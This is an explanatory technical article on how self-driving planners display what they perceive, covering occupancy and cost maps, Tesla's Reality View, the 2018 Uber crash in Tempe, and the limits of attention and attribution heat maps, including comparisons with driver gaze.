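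P3 also has a category for road users who are completely hidden, so the planner can be cautious near a blind corner. Sadat and colleagues tested this in 80 simulated scenes where one or two initially hidden vehicles failed to give way. P3 collided in 9.8 percent of runs, compared with 18.5 percent for a version that detected objects and predicted a few paths for each. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the hidden category may account for only part of the improvement.

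Predicted occupancy is easy to misread because each value describes one cell at one time. Suppose the network gives a 60 percent chance that a pedestrian will keep walking for the next 2 seconds and a 40 percent chance that they will stop. The map for 2 seconds ahead will then show up to 0.6 in one place and 0.4 in another. A viewer might see two faint pedestrians, and a display that hides values below 0.8 would show none, although both predicted outcomes contain exactly one.

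Sadat and colleagues object to cut-offs inside the driving software for a similar reason. A conventional detector discards objects below a chosen confidence, so the planner never receives them. P3 instead passes the probabilities to its planner.

### Laying the human path over the map

Software can compare a human's choice with predicted occupancy by placing the outline of the human's car on the grid at each moment and finding the highest probability under it. The outline and the grid must be for the same moment, because a cell that is occupied after 1 second may be free after 3.

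A high value may mean that the prediction was wrong, that the driver expected a gap to open, or that the driver took a risk. A low value is even less informative. At the crossing, the human stops 2 m short of the pedestrian, so the value under the car stays close to 0, as it would if the network had missed the pedestrian. The comparison only tests the map where the human drove, and careful drivers avoid the cells whose values matter most.

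P3's planner applies the same calculation to many candidate paths and turns the result into a cost:

safety cost = sum over times and classes of (*w* × *o* + *u* × *m* × *v*)

Here *o* is the highest probability of a class of road user in any cell under the car's outline, and *m* is the same maximum with a safety margin added to the outline. The car's speed is *v*, and *w* and *u* are learned weights. Suppose *w* is 100 and *u* is 2. If the probability in the pedestrian's cell is 0.784, driving over it at 10 m/s has a cost of 78.4 + 15.7, or about 94. At 3.5 m/s, the speed at which Model A reaches the crossing, the cost is about 84. If the car stops with the pedestrian's cell still outside its safety margin, the cost is zero.

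The planner adds up penalties for breaking traffic rules, discomfort and poor progress, and chooses the path with the lowest total. Because each penalty is named, an engineer can see how much the pedestrian layer contributed to each candidate path's total. If Model A had been built this way, that figure would largely settle why it braked.

### Learning a cost from the human path

The human path can also shape the map itself. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential early example, the Neural Motion Planner of 2019. The planner produces a cost map for every half second over the next 3 seconds. Each cell's value is how bad it would be for the car to be there at that time. The planner generates a varied set of paths that the car could physically drive, adds up the values at each path's positions and picks the path with the lowest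 total.

Nobody can say what the correct cost of a cell is, so Zeng and colleagues trained the map by comparison. For each recorded human path, they generated random alternatives and calculated this loss, which training then reduced:

loss = maximum over alternatives *i* of the sum over times *t* of max(0, *ĉ*ₜ − *c*ᵢₜ + *d*ᵢₜ + γᵢₜ)

At time *t*, *ĉ*ₜ is the cost at the human's position, *c*ᵢₜ is the cost at the alternative's position, and *d*ᵢₜ is the distance between the two positions. A fixed penalty, γᵢₜ, applies if the alternative breaks a rule at that time. The term for that time is 0 only if *ĉ*ₜ is lower than *c*ᵢₜ by at least *d*ᵢₜ + γᵢₜ. Only the alternative whose terms add up to the largest total counts.

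In the crossing scene, Model A is 4 m beyond the human after 4 seconds, and the harder-braking Model B is 3.3 m behind. Suppose the map gives the human's position a cost of 5 and both other positions a cost of 6. Without a rule penalty, Model A's term is 5 − 6 + 4 = 3 and Model B's is 5 − 6 + 3.3 = 2.3. If both were among the alternatives, training would push the cost of Model A's position to at least 4 above the human's, and the cost of Model B's to at least 3.3 above it. Stopping safely but early would then have almost as high a cost as standing on the crossing.

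A high-cost area on such a map may be dangerous, or it may just be somewhere human drivers tended not to be at that moment. The rule penalty could distinguish the two cases, but the examples Zeng and colleagues give are moving before a red light changes and colliding with other vehicles. Their labels contained only vehicles, so hitting a pedestrian might not have triggered the penalty.

Zeng and colleagues draw the planned path in red and the human's in blue, with coloured areas marking the cells the network scores best at each time. On the training recordings, the human's path should run through these cells, because the network was trained to score that path well. The overlap is informative only on new recordings, where it shows that the network has learned something general about where people drive.

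On new recordings, the Neural Motion Planner's planned position after 3 seconds was on average 2.35 m from the human's. A network that directly imitated the human path came closer, at 1.92 m, but its paths ran into other vehicles more than twice as often (1.72 percent against 0.78 percent). Even a network that saw only the car's past positions had a smaller error than the planner, at 2.03 m.

The cost map is faithful in the narrow sense that it determines which of the generated paths the planner chooses, but it doesn't show why a cell has a high cost. High costs on the crossing could come from the pedestrian, the queued car beyond or the crossing marked on the map.

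*Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) describes a planner that learned an interpretable cost function, made up of named costs, from human driving. P3 added predicted occupancy to this approach and trained the whole system together. It kept the rule that the human path must have a lower cost than the alternatives.

Sadat and colleagues found that P3's paths collided within 5 seconds in 1.78 percent of cases, compared with 2.94 percent for the 2019 planner with named costs and 5.22 percent for the Neural Motion Planner. They suggest that P3 did better than the Neural Motion Planner partly because P3's planner uses its perception consistently. However, P3 also checks the car's whole outline for collisions, while the Neural Motion Planner checked only the car's centre.

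After 5 seconds, P3 and a directly imitating network were almost equally close to the human path, at 3.34 m and 3.37 m away on average. However, the imitating network's paths collided in 12.29 percent of cases, about seven times as often as P3's.

Training the occupancy network and planner together also makes P3's map slightly harder to interpret. The planner's errors feed back into the occupancy network, so training could change an occupancy value to make the plan more like a human's, even if the map becomes less accurate. The separate penalty for wrong occupancy limits this, and Sadat and colleagues also scaled the feedback from the planner to keep training stable.

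More recent planners still score candidate paths, but often have no cost map to display. *GGDriver* (2026) notes that planners now learn to score their own candidates by driving quality. Its planner has no top-down map and uses the parts of the camera image that lie along each proposed path.

### Accurate maps that the planner may ignore

The Neural Motion Planner uses the same internal features in two branches, one producing the cost map and the other producing boxes around vehicles with their predicted movements. At the level of overlap that Zeng and colleagues treat as standard for driving, the boxes were more accurate than those of four specialised detectors. But the planner chooses its path from the cost map alone, so, as Sadat and colleagues point out, it could ignore its own detections.

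A simplified version of Model A shows how this can happen. Suppose its shared features are two numbers: *x*, which is 1 if a pedestrian is on the crossing and 0 otherwise, and *y*, the distance to the nearest stationary vehicle. The display draws a pedestrian whenever *x* is 1. The planner brakes at *v*² / (2(*y* − 5)), which stops the car 5 m behind the vehicle. At a speed *v* of 10 m/s and a distance *y* of 30 m, the braking is 2 m/s², the same as Model A's. The display always shows correctly whether a pedestrian is on the crossing, even though the planner never uses *x*.

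A planner may also respond to something its boxes don't show. At the crossing, the Neural Motion Planner would draw no box around the pedestrian, because it learned to draw boxes only around vehicles. But its cost branch receives the same laser scans, and it could learn from drivers who stopped at occupied crossings to assign those crossings a high cost. An engineer looking only at the boxes might think the car had stopped for no reason.

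Producing the boxes can also shape the shared features during training, so Zeng and colleagues tried training without them. They report that this made the planner worse, but that version also lacked the rule penalty. Their version with boxes and no penalty is a fairer comparison. Collisions within 3 seconds were almost the same, at 1.42 percent without the boxes and 1.40 percent with them. Adding the penalty reduced collisions to 0.78 percent. The boxes did help the planner stay on its side of solid yellow lines, reducing violations from 3.85 to 3.26 percent.

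Results from newer planners also suggest a modest benefit. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports that the TransFuser planner scores 83.6 on NAVSIM's extended rules when its training includes mapping the surroundings and detecting road users, and 82.6 when it does not. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) starts from a design whose planner runs independently of its auxiliary outputs. It keeps object detection to train the shared features and removes the other auxiliary outputs, which had slowed the system down without clearly improving closed-loop driving.

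Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, use perception modules only during training. One module helps the network discard irrelevant background, and another helps it group scenes with similar objects and planned paths. The method improved all six planners they tried, with a gain of 1.4 points on one of the strongest, so knowledge about objects can help a planner that has no object display.

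Researchers have also compared network weights to look for a link between the two branches. *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding* (2023) describes a network in which the planner and each auxiliary task assign their own weights to the channels of a shared set of features. The planner's weights were most similar to those for detecting and predicting road users and for drawing a top-down map. This is some evidence that the planner and these tasks rely on the same information. However, a channel can carry several kinds of information, and two branches can give it equal weight while using different parts of it, so an intervention test would be more direct.

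### Tesla's Reality View

Tesla's screens used to show grey models of nearby cars and lane lines, which a game engine drew from the driving software's list of objects. On 21 November 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 of its supervised driving software to the first US owners, with a new display called Reality View. An AI model generates every frame of the display, which looks like video from a camera following above the car.

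*不靠遊戲引擎 特斯拉車機即時生成路況* (陳, 2026) summarises posts on X in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained the system. A "universal vision encoder" converts the camera video into visual features 18 times a second. The features go both to a driving model with about 3 billion parameters, which controls steering and speed, and to a separate display model with about 1 billion. The display model adds noise to the frames it last generated, then removes it, guided by the latest features. Each pass covers four updates from the encoder and produces eight frames, which the screen plays at 36 frames a second.

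陳 concludes that the picture is the driving system's understanding of its surroundings. 钛媒体 goes further, stating that the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen are what the driving model is recognising at that moment. The writers drew these conclusions themselves, and neither follows from the shared features.

If the screen shows a pedestrian who is really there, the features very probably contained information about that pedestrian, because the display model has no other live view of the road. The driving model therefore had access to that information, which makes a blind spot in the cameras or the encoder less likely. As with the boxes, this doesn't show that the driving model used the information.

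The picture may not accurately show even what information the driving model receives. The display model has learned what streets usually look like, so it can fill in details that the features don't contain. 钛媒体 reports that the writing on road signs drifts and warps as the car passes, which is typical of generated video. Because the display model starts each pass from earlier frames, an object might stay on the screen briefly after it has disappeared from the encoder's features. The smaller display model may also leave out things that the driving model received.

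Musk acknowledges that the picture has a fairly long delay and expects to cut it by about 35 percent by feeding in newer features partway through each pass. According to the published figures, four encoder updates take 0.22 seconds and playing eight frames takes another 0.22 seconds. If a pass uses only the features available at its start, the frames are roughly 0.22 to 0.42 seconds old when they appear. At 10 m/s the car travels 2.2 to 4.2 m in that time, so the screen could show the car short of the crossing when it is already on it.

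In the statements these articles report, Tesla mostly describes how the picture is made and doesn't say which parts of the scene affect the driving. According to the release notes, Tesla's driving software, robotaxis and humanoid robot share the encoder, which was trained partly on millions of internet videos. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, describes the display as "pixels in, pixels out" and says it needs less computing power than the old one.

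Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Reality View also shows where the car intends to turn or park, with a floating arrow for the correct roundabout exit. A passenger can check the arrow against what the car does next, though it doesn't explain the choice. The realistic scenery doesn't help passengers check the decision, and only passenger studies can show whether it makes people trust the car more.

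### What the test car in Tempe detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software recorded.

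The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked an object at her position from then on but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
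| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Without them, it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. A box drawn on a screen at her position would have been roughly accurate, even though the predicted path used by the planner was wrong.

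A planner like P3's might cope better with the changing labels, because it adds up the costs of all classes. If the network's classification of an object shifted from vehicle to bicycle, the probability would move from one layer to another without disappearing. P3 also receives ten laser scans at once, so a change of label doesn't erase the object's movement. It would still have had to predict early enough that she would enter the car's lane.

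At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Its design did not allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

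The car detected her in plenty of time to stop but predicted her path too late. By an estimate from the NTSB's figures, it needed about 41 m to stop from 44 mph, because the software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s³. The car was about 108 m away when it first detected her and about 46 m away 2.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 m away, too close to stop.

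Even late braking might have prevented the collision. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its standard emergency braking system would have responded, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because slowing the car would have given her time to get out of the way. Uber's software automatically switched this system off whenever the software was driving.

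The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. While the car was moving, the operator's tablet showed the route and the car's movement. Nothing alerted her when the one-second pause began.

The broadcaster KQED published a still from Uber's playback of the data, taken about 1.3 seconds before impact. It marks distances ahead, the centres of the lanes and the car's path. According to the caption, the software had by then determined that emergency braking was needed, though the NTSB's final report puts that moment at 1.2 seconds before impact. A still like this can show where everything was, but not that a rule was about to delay the braking.

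The car's speed could also mislead someone watching a replay. The recorded plans show that, 3.6 seconds before impact, the software decided to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. The car then slowed from 44.6 to 43.2 mph between 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact. The pedestrian was approaching the car's lane at the time, so an observer could easily think the car was slowing for her.

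## How attention views and attribution maps are made

Boxes and predicted paths show what the software detected, but not which of those things affected the driving. Engineers narrow this down with heat maps, which highlight, usually in red, the parts of the camera image that had the most influence on the network's output.

An attention view shows weights that the network uses to combine parts of its input while it runs. A large weight can still have a small effect on the output. An attribution map comes from a separate calculation that estimates how much each part of the input affected the output, and this estimate can be wrong.

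### Weights inside the network

An attention network first computes a score for each location in the image. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / (exp(*e*₁) + exp(*e*₂) + … + exp(*e*ₙ))

Here *e*ᵢ is the score of location *i*, αᵢ is its weight, and *n* is the number of locations. If the scores are 2 for the pedestrian at the crossing, 1 for the queued car and 0 for a tree, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies the features at each location by that location's weight and passes the results on.

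Attention weights always add up to 1, so some parts of the image must receive weight even if the decision depended only on the car's speed. Later layers can also discard information from a region with a high weight. If Model A were an attention network, the pedestrian could have a weight of 0.67 and still have no effect on the braking.

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built an early driving model around attention weights. A convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across an image, turns each 160 by 80 pixel frame into a grid of 20 by 10 locations with 64 features each. A second network, which carries a memory from frame to frame, scores every location and computes the weights. Earlier attention models summed the weighted features across locations, but Kim and Canny kept the features of all 200 locations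 separate because summing discards position. The model uses these weighted features and the memory to predict 1 divided by the turning radius, which converts into a steering angle.

*Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) uses a weighted sum over 48 fixed, overlapping regions. Its network has a separate attention layer for each of four navigation commands, so the same image can produce one map for turning left and another for going straight.

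Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather. Attention cost almost no accuracy. On the three test sets, the average steering error was 2.54, 1.27 and 4.12 degrees without it, and at best 2.44, 1.18 and 4.15 degrees with it. They also trained versions with a penalty meant to spread the weights more widely. The maps changed visibly, while the error on the first test set stayed between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees. Networks that steer about equally well can therefore have quite different maps. (The penalty as printed is a constant, because the weights always add up to 1, so the code presumably used another formula.)

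A highlight's position is also less exact than it looks. Each location covers 8 by 8 pixels on the map, but after five layers of filters its features draw on an area more than 50 pixels wide. A highlight on the road surface could therefore reflect information about a car beside it. The map leaves out the network's memory, through which something seen several frames earlier can still affect the steering.

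### Removing highlights that make no difference

Kim and Canny expected attention to highlight some parts of the image that turn out not to matter. For example, road signs often stand among foliage, so a network has to process the foliage before it can rule out a sign, and the foliage gets some weight even when there is no sign.

The second stage therefore tests whether each highlighted region affects the steering prediction. The software enlarges the map eightfold, blurs it, and scatters 500 points over it at random, with more points where the weights are higher. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points from several consecutive frames into blobs. The software outlines each blob, blacks out the pixels inside it and runs the network again. If the steering prediction gets no worse, the software removes the blob from the map.

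This removed 62 percent of the blobs on one dataset and 58 percent on another. A passenger would have seen these blobs highlighted, although they had no measurable effect on the steering.

The remaining blobs are better evidence than the raw map, but the method can remove too much. If a network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, blacking out one at a time changes little, so the method removes both from the map. The test can also miss a blob that pulls the steering away from what the human did, because it measures only whether the prediction gets worse when a blob is blacked out. Because this network only steers, its maps cannot establish what made a car brake on a straight road.

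### Forcing the planner to use less

In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) tried to make the network itself produce a sparser map. They worked with ChauffeurNet, a Waymo planner that takes as input a set of top-down drawings of the scene, with separate drawings for the lanes, the route, the traffic lights and boxes around road users. Adding ordinary attention produced vague maps and moved the planned paths further from the human ones.

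Kim and Bansal's bottleneck multiplies the features at each location by a weight, attaches the location's coordinates, and pools the results into a single list of numbers. The list has limited capacity, so training favours weights that keep the information the planner needs. Compressing the road layout made either the maps dense or the planning worse, so they gave the planner a second, uncompressed input containing lane geometry and similar background.

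The map is therefore incomplete by design. It can show which road users the planner drew on, but the planner can also use lanes that the map doesn't highlight.

Kim and Bansal measure sparseness by the entropy of the attention weights, −(α₁ ln α₁ + … + αₙ ln αₙ), where lower values mean sparser maps. On their grid of 50 by 50 cells, evenly spread weights give 7.8, ten equally weighted cells give 2.3, and a single cell gives 0. After training on about 60 days of driving, the bottleneck version had sparser maps than ordinary attention, and its paths were slightly closer to the human driver's than those of the original ChauffeurNet. Attaching the coordinates made the maps even sparser but the paths slightly less accurate.

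The maps changed sensibly when Kim and Bansal edited the scene. When they deleted the vehicles, the highlight moved from the vehicles ahead to a stop sign. When they changed a red light to green, it moved from the lights to the vehicles ahead. But at some junctions the map barely highlighted the oncoming lanes, which a careful driver would check.

Kim and Bansal suggest that these failures may have occurred because the planner neglected the lanes or because the map failed to show that it used them. The second explanation is quite possible, since lane information can reach the planner through the uncompressed input. An engineer would need to know which is right, because the planner needs fixing only if it neglected the lanes.

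### Training the map to look right

A network can drive well even when its attention map is unreadable. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows a simulated scene in which the planner CIL++ correctly brakes for a pedestrian, but the reason isn't clear from its attention view.

They addressed this by training the map directly. For every training image, the simulator produced a mask covering vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and lights, lane markings and road borders, up to 20 or 40 m away depending on the town. Training then added a penalty for any difference between the mask and the attention weights:

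penalty = sum over locations of *M* × ln(*M* / *A*)

*M* is a location's share of the mask and *A* is its attention weight, averaged over the network's last attention layer. An object that covers more of the image gets a larger share, so a parked lorry counts for more than a distant pedestrian.

Suppose the mask at the crossing is half pedestrian and half queued car, and Model A's weights are 0.1 for the pedestrian and 0.9 for the car. The penalty is 0.51, even though the map would be a fairly good guide to what Model A uses. Porres and colleagues multiply this penalty by 10, making it 5.1, while the largest possible penalty for wrong steering and acceleration is 2. Training would therefore push Model A strongly towards giving the pedestrian and the car equal weight, whether or not the pedestrian affected the braking.

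The guidance improved the driving. With 14 hours of training data, the share of routes completed in an unfamiliar town rose from 41 to 79 percent. With 55 hours of more varied data, it rose only from 70 to 73 percent, but the cars committed fewer infractions. This suggests that the guided network made better use of the objects in the masks, especially when it had little training data.

The guided map is weaker evidence about any single decision than it looks, though. The network was trained to highlight pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings, so we should expect to find them highlighted. The map also cannot show what the network would have used without the guidance. The same problem arises when researchers train a network's attention on human gaze and then compare that attention with human gaze.

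### Estimating influence from outside

Attribution methods work on networks without attention layers. A widely used one is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed mainly for image classification. It starts from feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly each learned feature appears at each place in the image. For a chosen output *s*, it calculates a weight for each feature map *A*ₖ, then adds the maps together:

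*w*ₖ = average over all locations (*i*, *j*) of ∂*s* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, *w*₁*A*₁(*i*, *j*) + *w*₂*A*₂(*i*, *j*) + …)

The derivative ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ is how fast the output changes as the feature gets slightly stronger. Suppose Model A has one feature map for pedestrians, with a value of 4 at the crossing, and one for stationary vehicles, with a value of 3 at the queued car. If *s* is the strength of braking, the pedestrian map has a weight of 0, because Model A never uses it, and the vehicle map might have a weight of 0.5. The heat is then 0 at the crossing and 1.5 at the queued car, which correctly reflects the features Model A uses.

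If the engineer instead chooses the planned distance as *s*, the queued car reduces the output and its weight becomes −0.5. The formula replaces negative heat with 0, so the whole map is blank. This rule makes sense for image classification because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence in favour of a label. But a driving output often has no direction that naturally counts as "in favour", and an engineer who doesn't know about the rule could conclude that nothing in the image mattered.

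Averaging the derivatives also causes errors because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. If the planner reacts only to stationary vehicles in its own lane, the attribution map will also highlight cars parked at the roadside, because they appear on the same feature map.

*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced the derivative-free method that NVIDIA's engineers used for PilotNet, a network that steered a test car from a single front camera. The method averages all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, enlarges the deepest average to the size of the one before it, and multiplies the two. It repeats this until it reaches the input image, then scales the result to run from 0 to 1. The deep layers show which regions are relevant, and the early layers add sharp detail. The calculation needs less computation than running the network itself,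 so a screen in the car could show the result live.

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) show images with lane markings, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the road's edge highlighted. In one image, the line of a crosswalk is not highlighted. They also found that shifting the highlighted areas changed the steering far more than shifting the background did.

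PilotNet computes its steering command in three layers after the convolutional ones, but VisualBackProp leaves these out. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that the map therefore may not show what contributed to the output. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would have identical maps even if one braked for pedestrians and the other did not.

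The method also ignores the weights of the connections between layers, although the 2016 paper includes them in its definition of a pixel's contribution. A connection that suppresses a feature therefore counts the same as one that strengthens it. The paper argues that this simplification matters little when the filters are small.

### When the output is a path and the input is six cameras

A classifier outputs a score for each label and PilotNet outputs a single steering value, but a planned path consists of many positions. Anyone making an attribution map for a path has to reduce those positions to one number, and the choice of number can change the map.

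*Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the images from all six cameras into small patches, hides some of them, runs the planner again and measures the distance between the new path and the original. A set of patches scores well if the path stays almost the same when the planner receives only those patches, and changes a lot when only those patches are hidden. The method adds patches one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the combined score most, and uses that increase as the patch's value in the heat map. To save time, it first ranks groups of neighbouring patches and then the patches within each group.

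The second half of that score measures how much the planned path changes when an object is hidden. Model A's path reaches 9, 16, 21 and 24 m after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. With the queued car hidden, it would reach 10, 20, 30 and 40 m. The distance between the two paths is the square root of 1² + 4² + 9² + 16², or about 18.8 m. Hiding the pedestrian changes nothing, so in this case the score correctly identifies the queued car as the cause of the slowing.

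Another planner might brake for the pedestrian exactly as the human did. If the crossing were empty, it would brake for the queued car as Model A does. Hiding the pedestrian therefore moves its path by only 4.7 m, because it still stops for the queued car. The pedestrian alone determines where this planner stops, yet the pedestrian's score is only a quarter of the queued car's score for Model A.

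For Model A, the last position accounts for 72 percent of the squared distance, so a map based on the whole path mostly explains where the car will be in 4 seconds. An engineer who wants to know why the car is braking now would do better to compare the first second of each path. Sideways movements also count for little, since steering half a metre around a cyclist adds very little to the squared distance compared with several metres of braking.

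The six cameras' maps need a shared scale. If engineers scaled each map separately, the strongest patch behind the car would be as red as the strongest one in front, even if hiding the rear patch hardly moved the path. Yang and colleagues avoid this by ranking the patches from all the cameras together.

The method is much too slow to update a screen in a moving car. It took about 3 minutes per sample for the planner GenAD, 4.5 minutes for BridgeAD and 21 minutes for UniAD. The full search without grouping took nearly 1 hour 46 minutes on UniAD.

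Yang and colleagues also found that the maps can help identify risky plans, whether or not the maps look sensible. When the heat was concentrated in a few patches or cameras, the planned path tended to be further from the human's and more likely to hit something. Using three measures of concentration, a simple statistical model ranked a colliding plan as riskier than a collision-free one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using the number and arrangement of nearby objects instead gave at most 64 percent. These tests were open-loop, so they don't show whether the warning would help a planner that was actually driving.

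### What current planners make available

Grad-CAM is still in use. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (2026) includes many Grad-CAM maps of driving scenes, some for the planner VAD. Convolutional networks are also still used, and *PRIX* (2025) combines one with attention layers. But many newer planners consist mostly of transformers, which are networks built from repeated attention layers. Transformers have many weights to display, and it is less obvious which to choose.

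The planner in *Driving on Registers* compresses the image from each of its four cameras into 16 lists of numbers called registers. Each register has its own attention map. The front-camera maps highlight different things, such as a traffic light, the vehicle ahead or the edges of the road, while most of the rear-camera maps are nearly the same. One part of the planner uses the registers to propose paths, and another uses them to score those paths.

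The part of the model that proposes paths and the part that scores them give weight to different cameras. The proposing part relies on the front camera even for left turns, while the scoring part draws on the left or rear camera depending on how sharp the path is or whether it risks a collision. The scores decide which path the car takes, so an attention view of the proposing part alone could leave out the evidence behind that choice. To draw the scoring part's weights on the camera images, an engineer would also have to combine them with the maps of the individual registers.

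Gagvani and colleagues use a simpler arrangement. A single list of numbers, called the query, gathers information from one front camera through four attention layers. The query already contains the car's past motion and its route before it receives anything from the image. If the planner brakes mainly because the car was already braking, a heat map over the image can't show that. The attention weights will still add up to 1 across the image, and some may well fall on a pedestrian.

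In *S2Planner* (2026), the planner takes image features from around the points where a candidate path would appear in the camera views. Its attention will therefore tend to follow the road ahead, where a careful driver would also look. This resemblance comes largely from the design, so it is weak evidence that the network has learned what matters for driving.

### Choices that change only the picture

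Maps of the same decision by the same model can look very different depending on how they are made. In a transformer, the first choice is which layer and attention head to show. A head is one of several sets of weights that a layer computes in parallel. CIL++ has four layers with four heads each, so there are 16 sets to choose from. Porres and colleagues average the four heads of the last layer. If one head put 0.9 of its weight on a pedestrian and the other three put 0.1, the average would be 0.3, which would hide the fact that one head put almost all its weight on the pedestrian. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers are worse at separating one object from another.

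The colour scale and the threshold can matter just as much. Suppose a network, like Kim and Canny's, has 200 locations, and the pedestrian stands far enough to one side of the queued car to occupy a separate location. The pedestrian's location has a weight of 0.01, the queued car's has 0.02, and each of the others has about 0.0049.

| How the map is drawn | Pedestrian | Queued car | Everything else |
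|---|---|---|---|
| Colours run from 0 to 1 | 1% of full colour | 2% | 0.5% |
| Colours run from 0 to the highest weight | 50% | 100% | 24% |
| Colours run from the lowest weight to the highest | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Only weights above 15% of the highest | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Only weights above 60% of the highest | Hidden | Shown | Hidden |

The first map looks empty, the third shows two clear objects, and the last shows only the queued car. Selvaraju and colleagues used the 15 percent threshold to turn heat maps into boxes around objects, but here it would highlight the entire image.

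When software rescales each frame to its own highest value, as VisualBackProp does, the strongest spot is always fully red. A frame where one location barely stands out can then look like one dominated by a single object. The colour bar beside some of Kim and Canny's maps goes up to only 0.00008, so red there shows only that a value is high compared with the rest of the frame, not how large the effect was.

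Smoothing makes a coarse map look more precise than it is. Grad-CAM's maps had only 14 by 14 cells for the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, and software enlarges them to the size of the photograph. To add finer detail, the researchers multiply the enlarged map by a second kind of map that traces edges and textures. The outlines in the combined picture come from this second map, which looks nearly the same whichever object the engineer asks about.

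Smoothing cannot restore detail that the grid has lost. Suppose the camera described earlier, 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, produces an image 1,280 pixels wide. If the pedestrian is directly in front of the queued car, their feet and the bottom of the car are about 18 pixels apart. Shrinking the image to Kim and Canny's width of 160 pixels reduces that gap to about 2 pixels, and each location on their grid is 8 pixels wide. The pedestrian and the queued car would probably share a location, so the map would look much the same whichever of them the driving model was braking for.

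## Comparing what a model highlights with where drivers look

Engineers often check a heat map by comparing it with a gaze map of the same scene. If both are brightest on the pedestrian at the crossing, the model seems to be responding to what a person would notice. The value of that agreement depends partly on how researchers made the gaze map, because people look at different things when driving a car than when watching a screen.

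### Gaze recorded on the road

*Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) describes DR(eye)VE, a public dataset of about six hours of real driving. Eight drivers wore glasses that tracked their pupils and filmed the view ahead, while a camera on the car's roof filmed the road.

The glasses turn with the driver's head, so software has to transfer each gaze point from the glasses' video to the roof camera's. It finds matching details in the two images and calculates a transformation that lines them up. In theory this works only for flat surfaces, but Palazzi and colleagues found that objects still ended up in the right place.

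A driver looks at one place at a time, so a single frame would give only one gaze point. To make a map, the software collects the gaze points from 25 frames, or one second of video, centred on that frame. It turns each point into a small blurred spot, keeps the highest value where spots overlap, and scales the result to add up to 1. Even a brief glance at a traffic light stays on the map. However, half of that second comes after the frame, so the map for the moment a driver starts to brake partly shows where the driver looked afterwards.

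Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, point out two problems with such gaze recordings. The maps miss covert attention, such as following a pedestrian in peripheral vision. Drivers also look at trees, buildings and the sky, and the raw data doesn't distinguish these glances from useful ones.

Real driving is also mostly uneventful. Xia and colleagues counted an average of 0.04 pedestrians per frame in DR(eye)VE. Because no two drivers met exactly the same situation, nobody can check whether another driver would have looked elsewhere.

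### Gaze recorded in front of a screen

Xia and colleagues' dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive Attention (BDD-A), consists of 1,232 dashcam clips, each about ten seconds long and built around a braking event in a busy area. They showed the clips to 45 people with driving experience, who imagined they were instructors sitting beside a student driver and pressed a key whenever they would have stepped in. At least four people watched each clip, and each frame's map combines their gaze. The map can therefore show both a pedestrian and a queued car, even if each viewer looked at only one of them, while stray glances at things like trees mostly average out.

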